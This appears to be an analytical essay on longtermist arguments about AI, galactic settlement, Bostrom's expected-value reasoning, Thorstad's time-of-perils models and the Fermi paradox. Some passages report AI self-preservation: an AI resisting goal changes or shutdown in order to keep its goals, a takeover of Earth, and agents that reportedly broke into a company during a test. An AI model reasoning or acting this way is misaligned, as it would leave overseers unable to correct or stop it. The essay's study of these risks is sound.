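Tegmark suggests that people could follow as data. An AI could receive the two gigabytes needed to describe a person's DNA, then incubate and raise a baby, or it might assemble adults with the memories of people on Earth. Either would require humans to have first succeeded in giving the AI this goal.

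Governing such a civilisation would be harder than starting it. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a reply to an order sent across it could take 200,000 years. A reply from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would take five million years. A central government could not respond to events in time, so it would have to send out its rules in advance.

Tegmark uses game theory to argue that a hierarchy holds together only if its members are in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. A distant colony that would do better by ignoring the centre will eventually do so. The centre could reward loyalty with new discoveries, which travel at light speed and which it can share without losing. It could also station armed guards near the colony, but then it would have to trust the guards. The expansion of space will eventually prevent both rewards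 and orders from passing between groups of galaxies. Anyone who wanted billions of galaxies to serve a single purpose would therefore have to build that purpose into every probe before launch.

How long the purpose could last depends partly on how the universe ends. Tegmark considers five possibilities. In a Big Chill, the universe keeps expanding and grows cold and thin. In a Big Crunch the expansion reverses, and in a Big Rip it tears everything apart. In a Big Snap, space reaches a limit to how far it can stretch. The fifth is a "death bubble", a region where empty space has fallen into a lower-energy state. The bubble would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy whatever it met. Constant dark energy leads to the Big Chill, which leaves the most time. The case for caring about early AI doesn't depend much on which ending is right, provided there are billions of years left.

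### Why the first goals might decide everything

The pivot argument joins this physics to a forecast about AI. It has four premises:

1. Only machines can travel and build across the distances between galaxies.
2. One superintelligence, or one group controlling it, will dominate before the expansion begins.
3. That system and its copies will keep the same goals for as long as the expansion lasts.
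4. The people who build the system can choose its goals.

If all four claims are true, a few people on Earth will decide how everything within reach is used. Tegmark supports parts of this argument and gives some of the best reasons to doubt the rest.

### Do only machines travel that far?

Machines have an advantage in interstellar travel because they need no life support and can last through a voyage of millions of years. Biological settlers might still settle the Milky Way. A ship at 1 per cent of light speed would cross it in about ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age, though only the travellers' remote descendants would arrive.

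Tegmark answers that civilisations that expand quickly take up most of the available space, so most life that ever exists will be of the ambitious kind. This assumes that somebody builds machines capable of such fast expansion. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, complains that Tegmark ignores how hard it is in practice to build a superintelligence and treats the laws of physics as the only limit. The criticism also applies to self-copying probes.

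Even if only machines can make the journey, people could still decide where the machines go and what they build. The machines' own goals would matter only if people lost control of them or gave it up.

### Would one system dominate?

Tegmark argues that a fast intelligence explosion would make a takeover easier, while a slow one would probably leave many competitors. In the Prometheus story, the team gets far ahead before anyone notices. Robert Wiblin, interviewing Tegmark for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that the explosion might instead be more gradual, because AI could get harder to improve as it approaches the best possible design (Wiblin and Harris, 2022, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*). Tegmark agreed that this was possible, and said he would not bet with complete confidence on superintelligence arriving at all.

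A head start on Earth might also matter little in space. Suppose two rivals send probes to Andromeda, one at 50 per cent of light speed and the other at 50.5 per cent. The faster probe arrives about 50,000 years earlier, so its makers could launch thousands of years late and still win. To stay ahead, the leader would have to stop its rivals from launching, or keep improving its probes until physics allowed no further gains.

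Tegmark thinks two civilisations that have reached the limits of technology would find it hard to conquer each other. He is talking about civilisations that meet in space, but the same would apply to rival powers from Earth if none of them won early on. They might divide the galaxies by treaty. The early decisions would still have enormous consequences, but the outcome would depend on a bargain between several powers with different goals.

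Aliens could also make the forecast wrong. Tegmark guessed on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark* that there is no other technological civilisation in the observable universe. If he is wrong, other civilisations may already occupy some of the galaxies humanity could reach.

### Would its goals stay fixed?

The most important premise is that an advanced AI would keep its goals, because a civilisation whose goals kept changing for a million years could end up anywhere. There is a good argument for this premise. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems can predict that it will prove fewer of them if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Tegmark makes the same point about switching a system off, because an AI cannot achieve most goals unless it keeps running. He concludes that people may have only a short time to give an AI its goals, after it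 stops being "too dumb to get you" and before it becomes "too smart to let you".

Accidental damage to the goals looks manageable. If a probe stores three copies of its instructions, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, a majority vote among them would fail about three times in a trillion. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in 10^17. Biology offers a similar example of stability, since the genetic code, the rules by which cells translate DNA into proteins, has barely changed in more than three billion years. But the same code has produced both bacteria and whales, so preserving a set of rules exactly does not guarantee that whatever follows them will stay the same.

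An AI might also change its goals deliberately. Tegmark thinks that the tendency to revise goals in light of new experience increases with intelligence, and he uses humans as an example. Evolution gave people feelings such as lust and hunger to make them reproduce, but people now follow those feelings even when this defeats the original purpose, as when they use contraception. In the Prometheus story, the team members keep their AI off the internet partly because they don't know how its goals will change as it improves itself.

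Some goals also stop making sense as an AI learns more. According to sive.rs, Tegmark argues that of the goals we can currently program, only those about physical quantities, such as energy or the arrangement of particles, are sure to stay well defined. Human goals are vaguer. An AI instructed to protect human lives would have to decide whether an emulation counts as a human life, and its instructions might not cover the case.

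The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that the starting point matters as much as the argument assumes. He suggested in a debate with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that a superintelligence might very probably arrive at compassionate values even if it began with nasty ones. He rejects the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, as misleading. But he admitted that he had tried to convince himself that superintelligence would turn out compassionate and had not quite succeeded.

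Tegmark allows for something similar when civilisations meet. He writes that some might have goals as rigid as a virus's, while others might change theirs when they heard a better argument. The more persuasive civilisation's goals would then spread through the other's territory at the speed of light.

A defender of the pivot argument can reply that an AI revises its goals using standards it already has, so whoever set those standards would still have influenced everything that followed, even if the goals changed many times. This reply supports the claim that early choices have permanent effects, but it doesn't show that the people making them can steer the result. They could not predict the goals of an AI after a million years of reflection, just as the first farmers could not have predicted modern law. They could steer the future only if the AI's goals were unusually stable or the revisions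 were predictable.

### Can anyone choose the goals?

Tegmark divides the technical problem into three parts: an AI must learn people's goals, adopt them and retain them. Watching how people behave may help it learn their goals, because actions reveal preferences that nobody thinks to state. But an AI can understand people's goals without adopting them. If developers cannot solve all three parts, they have to decide whether to build the system at all.

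Developers who could fix the goals would still have to decide whether they should. Tegmark asks whether anyone today would want people from 1,500 years ago to have much say in how the world is run. If not, it is hard to justify imposing today's ethics on beings who may be far wiser. He looks for principles that many moral traditions could share, such as promoting a variety of good experiences and letting conscious beings pursue their own aims. He also wants a future that most people alive today would regard as happy. This can conflict with freedom, since free beings may choose a future that people today would hate.

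### Attractive futures and warnings about Earth

Tegmark included utopias alongside the disasters because he thinks people need a future to aim for. He told Wiblin and Harris that when students come to him for career advice, he first asks what future excites them. A student who could only list ways of dying would have a terrible plan, he said, and would not even improve her odds of survival. He thinks society makes the same mistake when nearly every film about the future is a dystopia. He also argues that people cooperate and accept sacrifices only if they can imagine what they stand to gain. He doesn't think AI researchers alone should decide what to aim for, because knowing how to train a neural network gives no special insight into what makes people happy.

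Tegmark's public statements in 2026 have been more urgent, and mostly about Earth. *Mankind's fate at the hinge of history*, a March opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes his move from the book's "mindful optimism" to warnings about a "suicide race" between companies. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Democracy Now! interviewed him for *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. He called the latest systems an "alien type of being" with goals of their own. Using the example of zoos, where humans are not the ones in the cages, he warned that people might lose control of what happens "here on Earth".

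In a later interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, Tegmark described superintelligence as a new species because it could maintain its complexity and copy itself, which is almost word for word how he defined life in 2017. According to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), he then asked whether humans would remain in charge of the Earth, and why they should agree to give that up. His example of a conflict was robots that want to demolish houses in California to make room for data centres. Such a dispute could go badly for people within years, even if the robots' goals didn't last a million years and their probes never left the solar system.

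## From cosmic numbers to priorities: the expected-value argument

Someone choosing between AI safety, malaria prevention and faster technological progress needs to know both how large the future could be and how much each option would change the chance of reaching it. The expected-value argument multiplies that change in probability by the value of the future. Bostrom used it to argue that preventing extinction should take priority over almost everything else, including faster progress.

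### The cost of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, started from the fact that stars are burning and nobody is using their energy. Each year before people settle around them, possible lives go unlived. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it has 10^13 stars. If a computer running on one star's energy performs 10^42 operations a second and a human mind needs 10^17, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once. With lives lasting a century, a century's delay would mean 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 for every second. If each star instead supported ten billion biological people, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

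Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put safety before speed, even though bringing settlement forward by one second would seem to do more good than any charity. Delay removes a little of a very long future, whereas extinction removes all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use them for just one billion, raising the probability of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. Realistic delays last years or decades, so Bostrom reduced the utilitarian's task to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!"

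Many writers now use "astronomical waste" for the value that would be lost through extinction, although Bostrom meant the value lost through delay. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* suggests "astronomical stakes" for the loss from extinction.

Bostrom's conclusion assumes that extra good lives keep adding value however many there already are, and that a life's date makes no difference to its worth. It doesn't require utilitarianism. He thought it was compatible with some discounting of later lives, but the discount would have to be tiny. At 1 per cent a year, 10^58 lives that begin 14,000 years from now count for less than one life today. Economists often use higher rates. Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because they see no reason why suffering should matter less for happening later.

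### Probability times value

The argument fits in one line:

expected gain = change in the probability of a good future × value of that future

Suppose the future at stake contains 10^58 lives, Bostrom's later total for emulated minds across the reachable universe. An action that raises the probability of that future by 10^-40 then adds 10^18 expected lives, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive. To match saving everyone now alive, it would need to raise the probability by only 8 × 10^-49, roughly the chance of winning a one-in-ten-million lottery seven times in a row.

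Doubts about the 10^58 figure barely change this. If it has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, the expected number of lives is still 10^49. Even counting only Bostrom's 10^35 biological lives, an improvement of about 10^-25 is enough to outweigh everyone alive.

Such large numbers also make the formula hard to use. A donation to a malaria charity saves people who will go on to vote, invent things and have children, and this could easily shift the chance of extinction up or down by 10^-40. AI safety work could also shift it either way, since a technique that makes a system easier to control may encourage its developer to release it sooner. When every option has some effect on the cosmic future, people can rank them only if they can tell which effects are helpful and roughly how big they are.

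### A danger that returns every century

The formula assumes that people need to achieve survival only once. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, asks in *High risk, low reward* (2023) what happens if the danger keeps returning. For the sake of argument, he accepts expected-value reasoning, a utilitarian way of counting lives, and the pessimists' belief that the risk is high.

In his simplest model, every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

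v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

With a 20 per cent risk each century, the terms are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, which add up to 4, so humanity can expect four more centuries. Eliminating all of this century's risk would make humanity certain to survive the century, after which it would face the same odds as before and could expect another four. The expected total would therefore rise by only one century, from four to five.

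High risk therefore makes reducing risk less valuable, because if humanity survives this century, it will probably die out in a later one. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent adds a twentieth of a century to humanity's expected future. Cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent adds half a century if the risk in later centuries stays at 2 per cent.

A constant risk of 20 per cent a century also makes the expected cosmic total negligible. The chance of lasting 100,000 years, the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, is then about 10^-97. Multiplying that by 10^58 lives gives far less than one expected life.

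Thorstad also considers a model in which the value of each century grows with the cube of time, as the space settlers occupy would if they spread out in all directions. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 per cent, and 75 million times if it is 0.2 per cent. Growth therefore strengthens the case for reducing risk for both pessimists, who think the risk is high, and optimists, who think it is low, but far more for optimists. Assuming that people today can influence the risk in all later centuries doesn't help the pessimist's case much either. In the model without growth, cutting the risk in every century from now on by 10 per cent adds only five-ninths of a century's value if the risk is 20 per cent.

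### What has to be true for the danger to pass

Pessimists can reply that the risk will fall. This is Sagan's idea of technological adolescence, which Thorstad calls the time of perils. He models it as a number of dangerous centuries followed by a permanent drop in risk. The table gives his results for the value of reducing this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, as a multiple of the value of the present century.

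| Extinction risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Bostrom's reasoning holds only if the period of danger is short and the safety afterwards is very good. In the extreme case, AI is the only serious danger, it arrives this century, and nothing threatens those who survive it. Thorstad's equation then reduces to the simple formula, probability times value, and Bostrom's reasoning is correct. It can be wildly wrong if there are many serious dangers to survive.

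Bostrom's 10^58 lives are spread over about 300 million centuries of starlight. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a civilisation would need to keep its extinction risk down to about two in a billion per century, a hundred million times lower than 20 per cent. If the risk fell only to one in a million per century, civilisation would still last 100 million years on average, long enough to fill the Milky Way.

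Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting such a fall and finds them all weak. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither explained how this would reduce the risk so much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on clean air. But in his model the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists think it comes from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it.

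Settling space would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. He grants that settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for each other's disasters, but such settlements are millennia away. Even then, a hostile AI that transmitted copies of itself by radio would reach other settlements as soon as any warning did.

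In a footnote, he sets aside the most relevant reason here, that AI itself might end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single system capable of managing every other danger. Anyone who gives this reply has to assume that the transition will be over within a century or two, and that the system will then prevent wars, plagues and rival AIs almost without fail for millions of years. Its goals must also remain good throughout, or its control would itself be the catastrophe. Tegmark's case for AI as the turning point has similar premises, that one system will dominate and keep its goals, and the doubts about those premises apply here too.

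### Effects that later events can cancel

The effect of a particular donation might not last, even if civilisation does. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* compares spending $1 million on public health programmes with spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. Public health programmes can save a life for about $3,000, so the money would save some 333 people and give them around 10,000 years of healthy life in total.

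To estimate how much a million dollars could improve humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years, Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for that time, it could raise the chance by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so he estimates that it would raise the chance by 2 × 10^-14. He considers this far too pessimistic but uses it to test whether the case for the long-run future survives unfavourable assumptions.

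His model begins a thousand years from now and assumes that people eventually spread through space at a constant speed. They occupy a growing sphere, so the number of stars they have reached rises with the cube of the time they have been travelling. In outline, the gain from the donation is

p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars reached by time t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the 2 × 10^-14, and e^(−rt) is the chance that no later event has cancelled the donation's effect by time t. Tarsney calls such events "exogenous nullifying events", and r is the expected number per year. For example, a war in the year 5000 might destroy the civilisation that the donation helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere and used the same stars. In both cases, the world ends up the same however the donor spent the money.

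An exponential decline eventually overtakes cubic growth, so the total is finite. If stars are evenly spread, and ignoring any wait before settlement starts, the value from space is proportional to 1/r⁴, where r is the rate of cancelling events. If these events are ten times as frequent, the donation is worth ten thousand times less. Thorstad's 20 per cent a century corresponds to one such event every 450 years on average, and settlers moving at a tenth of the speed of light would have travelled only 45 light years by then. The value of each star is just as uncertain. Tarsney considers both 300 million people living on planets around an average star and Bostrom's computers, which could support the equivalent of 10^25 happy people.

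Tarsney concludes that people who simply maximise expected value should usually favour the far future, even on his unfavourable assumptions. He also finds that, on some reasonable views, this advantage comes mostly from very unlikely scenarios with enormous payoffs. This is partly because the payoff grows with the fourth power of how rare cancelling events are. Suppose a donor thinks there is one chance in a thousand that these events are ten times rarer than her best guess. The payoff would then be ten thousand times as large, so even after weighting by probability, this scenario adds ten times as much to the expected value as her best guess does. Her decision would therefore depend mostly on a scenario she thinks is very unlikely.

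Nobody has good evidence about r. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, and research on shorter-range forecasts suggests that accuracy declines the further ahead they look. He keeps r constant partly for simplicity and partly because he thinks any time of perils will probably be largely over by the time his model begins.

### Refusing to bet on tiny probabilities

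Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny chance of a vast payoff override a near-certain good. Many people see fanaticism as a reason to reject the whole expected-value calculation. They would save 333 people for certain rather than take a 10^-40 chance of creating a galactic civilisation, even if the gamble has the higher expected value.

It is harder to find a rule that gives this answer without giving bad ones elsewhere. One option is to ignore any probability below, say, one in a trillion. But in Tarsney's estimate, the $1 million changes the probability of survival by less than that, so a donor following the rule would ignore that change, even though humanity's combined effort changes the probability by one percentage point. If every donor ignores their own share, nobody pays for the improvement. Voters in a large enough election could justify staying at home in the same way.

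This reply works when many small contributions add up to a substantial change, but not when the payoff itself is improbable, as it may be if it depends on self-copying probes, conscious computers and almost perfect safety for hundreds of millions of years. Even together, the donors would then have only a small chance of securing the payoff, which may not be possible at all. People can also avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on how much any outcome can be worth, but then they have to accept that, close to the limit, a further trillion happy lives would add almost no value.

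The objection is weaker against large decisions about AI. If the danger is close to what the more worried experts believe, a government's decision on whether to require safety tests might change the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. People buy insurance against events less likely than that.

### People who will never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. If humanity dies out, the 10^58 people who might have lived will never exist, so extinction would not be bad for them. It would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the loss would be billions of lives.

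Bostrom considered this view in 2003. If nobody then alive was going to see the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people. He thought this made extinction a very important problem but not an overriding one, roughly on the scale of poverty, hunger and disease.

The view has trouble with large decisions because they change who is born. A new energy policy changes where people work and whom they meet, so after a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed without it. If the policy leaves the world of 2300 poor and polluted, its inhabitants can't say that it made them worse off, because without it they would never have lived. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that there is little wrong with the policy, although most people think there is something wrong with it.

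A defender can add that creating miserable lives is bad, although failing to create happy ones is not. This principle gives a reason to reject a policy that leads to miserable lives, but not one that leads to lives merely much worse than they could have been. It also gives no reason to fill the galaxies. Critics ask why a future person's suffering should count against creating them if their happiness doesn't count in favour. Philosophers have not settled this question, so anyone who rests the case for AI safety on 10^58 lives is relying on a disputed answer.

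### The case from present lives

About eight billion people are alive now. An illustrative 1 per cent chance that AI will kill all of them means 80 million expected deaths, compared with about 62 million deaths each year from all causes. This reasoning doesn't depend on other galaxies, conscious computers or any view about the unborn. Thorstad's argument doesn't undermine it either, since the people saved this century have benefited even if a different disaster ends humanity in the next. He also says that some efforts to reduce existential risk may be justified by their benefits to people alive today.

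Whether such work is better than other good causes depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk. To match the 333 lives that $1 million can save through public health, the same money would have to lower the chance that everyone dies by about four in a hundred million. Tarsney mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If so, each million dollars would prevent about 800 expected deaths, more than twice as many as the health programmes. On Tarsney's own lower bound, $1 million would prevent 0.00016 expected deaths, and the health programmes would save about two million times as many lives.

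So people who agree with Todd about what money can achieve don't need to appeal to the cosmic future, at least to justify the first $100 billion. It matters to those who think money can hardly change the risk, and they are the ones who have to rely on tiny probabilities. Neither estimate is specifically about AI.

### Bostrom's 2026 argument for launching sooner

Counting only present people also changes the value of developing AI quickly, because AI might save their lives as well as end them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Around 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence with the right goals could cure most of what kills them, including old age.

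He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, because their death rate would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

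Since the choice is not realistically between now and never, Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait in his model is eight months. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the wait is 9.4 years, and at 5 per cent it is best to launch immediately. Discounting later years of life by 3 per cent a year lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have a finished system to test, so he favours reaching that stage quickly and pausing just before full deployment.

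The short waits partly reflect a simplification. Bostrom represents 40 remaining years as a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. The real number is about 62 million, because much of the world's population is young. Using today's death rate in the same equation lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. The true wait would be slightly shorter, since the death rate rises as people age.

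The conclusion changes much more if future people count. It makes sense to wait until the harm from another year's delay would outweigh the benefit of another year of safety work. The table applies this rule to a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, on the assumption that a successful launch would end the other dangers.

| Whose lives count | Cost of waiting a year | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
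|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, in Bostrom's model | 1 in 40 of them dies | 19% | 8 months |
| People alive now, at today's death rate | 1 in 130 of them dies | 6% | 11 years |
| Everyone who might ever live, with serious dangers besides AI | 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from another cause | 1% | 29 years |
| Everyone who might ever live, with only natural dangers besides AI | 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction from another cause | 0.001% | 94 years |
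| Everyone who might ever live, with no danger besides AI | A billionth of the future goes unused | 0.000001% | 160 years |

The last row uses the exchange rate from *Astronomical Waste*, ten million years of delay for one percentage point of risk. Few people expect safety research to keep improving at a steady rate for 160 years, but the gap between 160 years and eight months shows how much the result depends on which people are counted.

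Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out in detail a case he made in 2003 and does not reverse his position. He wrote in 2003 that people with a person-affecting view should care about speed, provided there was some chance, which he put at 1 per cent or more, that people then alive would live to enjoy the benefits. The 2026 paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work, which he admits in the online edition "might never get done". He also says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

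One commenter on the LessWrong post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* doubted that readers would notice the restriction, and expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a general argument for going faster, even though the calculation leaves out most of the moral and practical problems. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, only as one part of a more complicated ethics. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent.

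The people who decide when to launch may have personal reasons to hurry. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more risk. An elderly head of state or company founder has fewer years to wait for a safer system. They would benefit along with everyone else if the gamble succeeded, but the young would lose the most if it failed.

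## What the silence of the sky implies: the Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Great Filter argument starts from astronomy, whereas most estimates of extinction risk start from particular dangers on Earth, such as nuclear war or AI. If many civilisations have reached humanity's stage and none has gone on to spread through space, something probably stops them, and it might stop humanity too. The argument's strength depends on how often civilisations arise, which nobody knows. Other civilisations would also change what is at stake, because Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives assumes that humanity has no rivals for the galaxies.

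### From dead matter to the stars

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed the steps that lead from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space:

1. A suitable star system
2. Molecules that copy themselves, such as RNA
3. Simple single cells
4. Complex single cells
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Life with many cells
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
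8. A civilisation at humanity's present stage
9. Expansion through space

Hanson saw good reasons to expect some civilisations to take the last step. Life on Earth has spread into every habitat it could use, and even if most members of a species preferred to stay home, a few willing settlers would be enough. They would change the places they settled, for example by building Dyson spheres. Yet astronomers can explain what they see by lifeless processes. Of about a billion trillion (10^21) stars, none seems to have produced an expansion that has reached Earth or become visible from it.

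At least one step must therefore be much harder than it looks. The Great Filter is whatever step or steps stop nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The table groups Hanson's steps into three stages, with invented probabilities, and starts from 10^21 stars.

| | Life begins | Life produces a civilisation like ours | That civilisation expands | Civilisations that reach our stage |
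|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter behind us | 10^-15 | 10^-6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Filter on both sides | 10^-8 | 10^-4 | 10^-10 | 1 billion |
| Filter ahead of us | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10^-19 | 10^18 |

The expected number of expanding civilisations is 0.1 in every row, so each gives about a 90 per cent chance of a silent sky, but humanity's prospects differ enormously. If the filter is behind us, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of expanding. If it is ahead, 10^18 civilisations have got this far and practically all have stopped. In a mailing-list message, *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson (1996) put humanity's chance in that case at one in 10^20 and called for an obsessive search for possible disasters.

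A civilization could fail to expand without going extinct. Hanson allowed, for example, that travel between the stars might be practically impossible. Any filter still ahead of us would lower the chance of settling the galaxies, but it would threaten people's lives only if it worked by killing them.

### Why Earth's history proves so little

Life on Earth appeared within several hundred million years of the planet's formation. This seems to suggest that the early steps are easy, but an observer selection effect weakens the evidence. As Bostrom (2008) points out in *Where Are They?*, every civilisation will find that intelligent life arose on its own planet, whether this happens on many suitable planets or on one in a million billion.

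The time each step took on Earth is also a misleading measure of how hard it was. Hanson compares evolution to someone with an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so the person almost always fails. When all five do open in time, the last two take about 0.24 hours each on average, even though one is ten times harder than the other. Successful attempts have to fit within the hour, so the very hard locks all take about the same time in them. Similarly, a step that took evolution 500 million years on Earth might typically take 500 billion.

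Hanson found roughly equal gaps between major changes in the fossil record, as this model predicts, and estimated that life had passed seven to nine hard steps. Adding a suitable star and a final step of avoiding self-destruction to nine hard steps gives eleven steps. If the chance of passing each is one in a hundred, the chance of passing all eleven is one in 10^22, which is small enough to explain the silence. Humanity would then have passed ten of the eleven steps and have a 1 per cent chance of passing the last. Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in biological evolution.

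Ellery notes that other researchers have criticised the idea that evolution had to pass such hard steps. If they are right, more of the Great Filter has to lie ahead of us.

### Why life on Mars could be bad news

Bostrom hopes that space probes will find Mars completely lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets around the same star, it would probably have started on millions of others in the galaxy, and its origin could not be the main filter. Fossils of more complex creatures would be worse, since they would rule out more of the past steps. If probes found only bacteria, people could still hope that the main filter was the evolution of complex cells from simple ones, which took about 1.8 billion years on Earth and, as far as anyone knows, happened only once. A fossil of something like a vertebrate would leave few past steps that could be the main filter.

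The argument works only if Martian life began separately from life on Earth. If microbes had travelled between the two planets, the discovery would show that life can spread between neighbouring planets but would be little evidence of how often it starts. By the same reasoning, a radio message from another civilisation would be bad news, because it would show that others had reached our stage. Hanson thought the news would be worse the closer they were.

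A future filter would have to stop almost every civilisation. If 99 per cent of 10^18 civilisations destroyed themselves, 10^16 would still be left. Bostrom therefore thinks asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates, since some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. The collapse of an empire is also a poor candidate, because a species could recover from a thousand such collapses over billions of years. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that almost every advanced civilisation discovers and that destroys nearly all of them.

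Researchers have also proposed gentler filters. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that intelligent species cannot sustain exponential growth, so they never fill the galaxy. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, attributes the silence to falling birth rates. He projects that if fertility settles at about 1.35 children per woman, the human population will fall to ten thousand around the year 3000, and suggests that other intelligent species decline in the same way. Hanson's point about exceptions applies to both ideas. A community that kept having large families would eventually make up most of the population, and a single species that kept expanding slowly would have had time to cross the galaxy.

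### Multiplying ranges instead of best guesses

All of this assumes that the silence needs a surprising explanation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the silence seems surprising only because people put a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation and then treat the answer as reliable.

Suppose the chance that life starts on a suitable planet is equally likely to be one in ten or one in 10^30. The average is about one in twenty, and at that rate a galaxy with billions of suitable planets would be full of life. But there is an even chance that life is so rare that it exists only on Earth. An empty galaxy would astonish only someone who relied on the average instead of considering both possibilities.

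Sandberg and colleagues give a fuller example with nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the best guess for each, 0.1, gives one civilisation per billion stars. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10^-44. They instead had a computer repeatedly pick a random value for each factor from its range and multiply the values. The galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time, because several factors were sometimes small together.

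For the real Drake equation, they estimated how uncertain scientists are about each factor. The widest range by far was for the origin of life. Nobody knows which chemical reactions started it, how much of a planet's surface could host them, or how many unlikely events had to coincide. They gave the rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude around a generous middle value of one origin per planet. The average number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They put the probability that humanity is alone at 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe.

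Those figures rest on the three researchers' own judgement, so they also combined other people's published guesses at random. This gave a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Even when they set every factor except the origin of life to the most optimistic published value, the chances were 41 and 32 per cent. An empty galaxy is therefore unsurprising under any of these approaches.

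They calculated these probabilities before taking the silence into account. How much the silence adds depends on what people think it has ruled out.

| What the silence has ruled out | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% | 38% |
| Civilisations around 1,000 stars chosen at random | 53% | 39% |
| Any civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
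| Civilisations that use most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Any civilisation that permanently settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio searches barely change the result, because ordinary transmissions like ours could be detected from only about 60 light years away, a tiny fraction of the distance across the galaxy. The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence, but only if civilisations would settle the galaxy once they could.

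### Is the silence still a warning?

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon die out. At least one factor in the Drake equation must be small, and it is most likely the one that could be smallest. In their model, the silence lowers the median estimate of how many planets develop life by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowers the median estimate of a civilisation's lifetime by a factor of about two at most.

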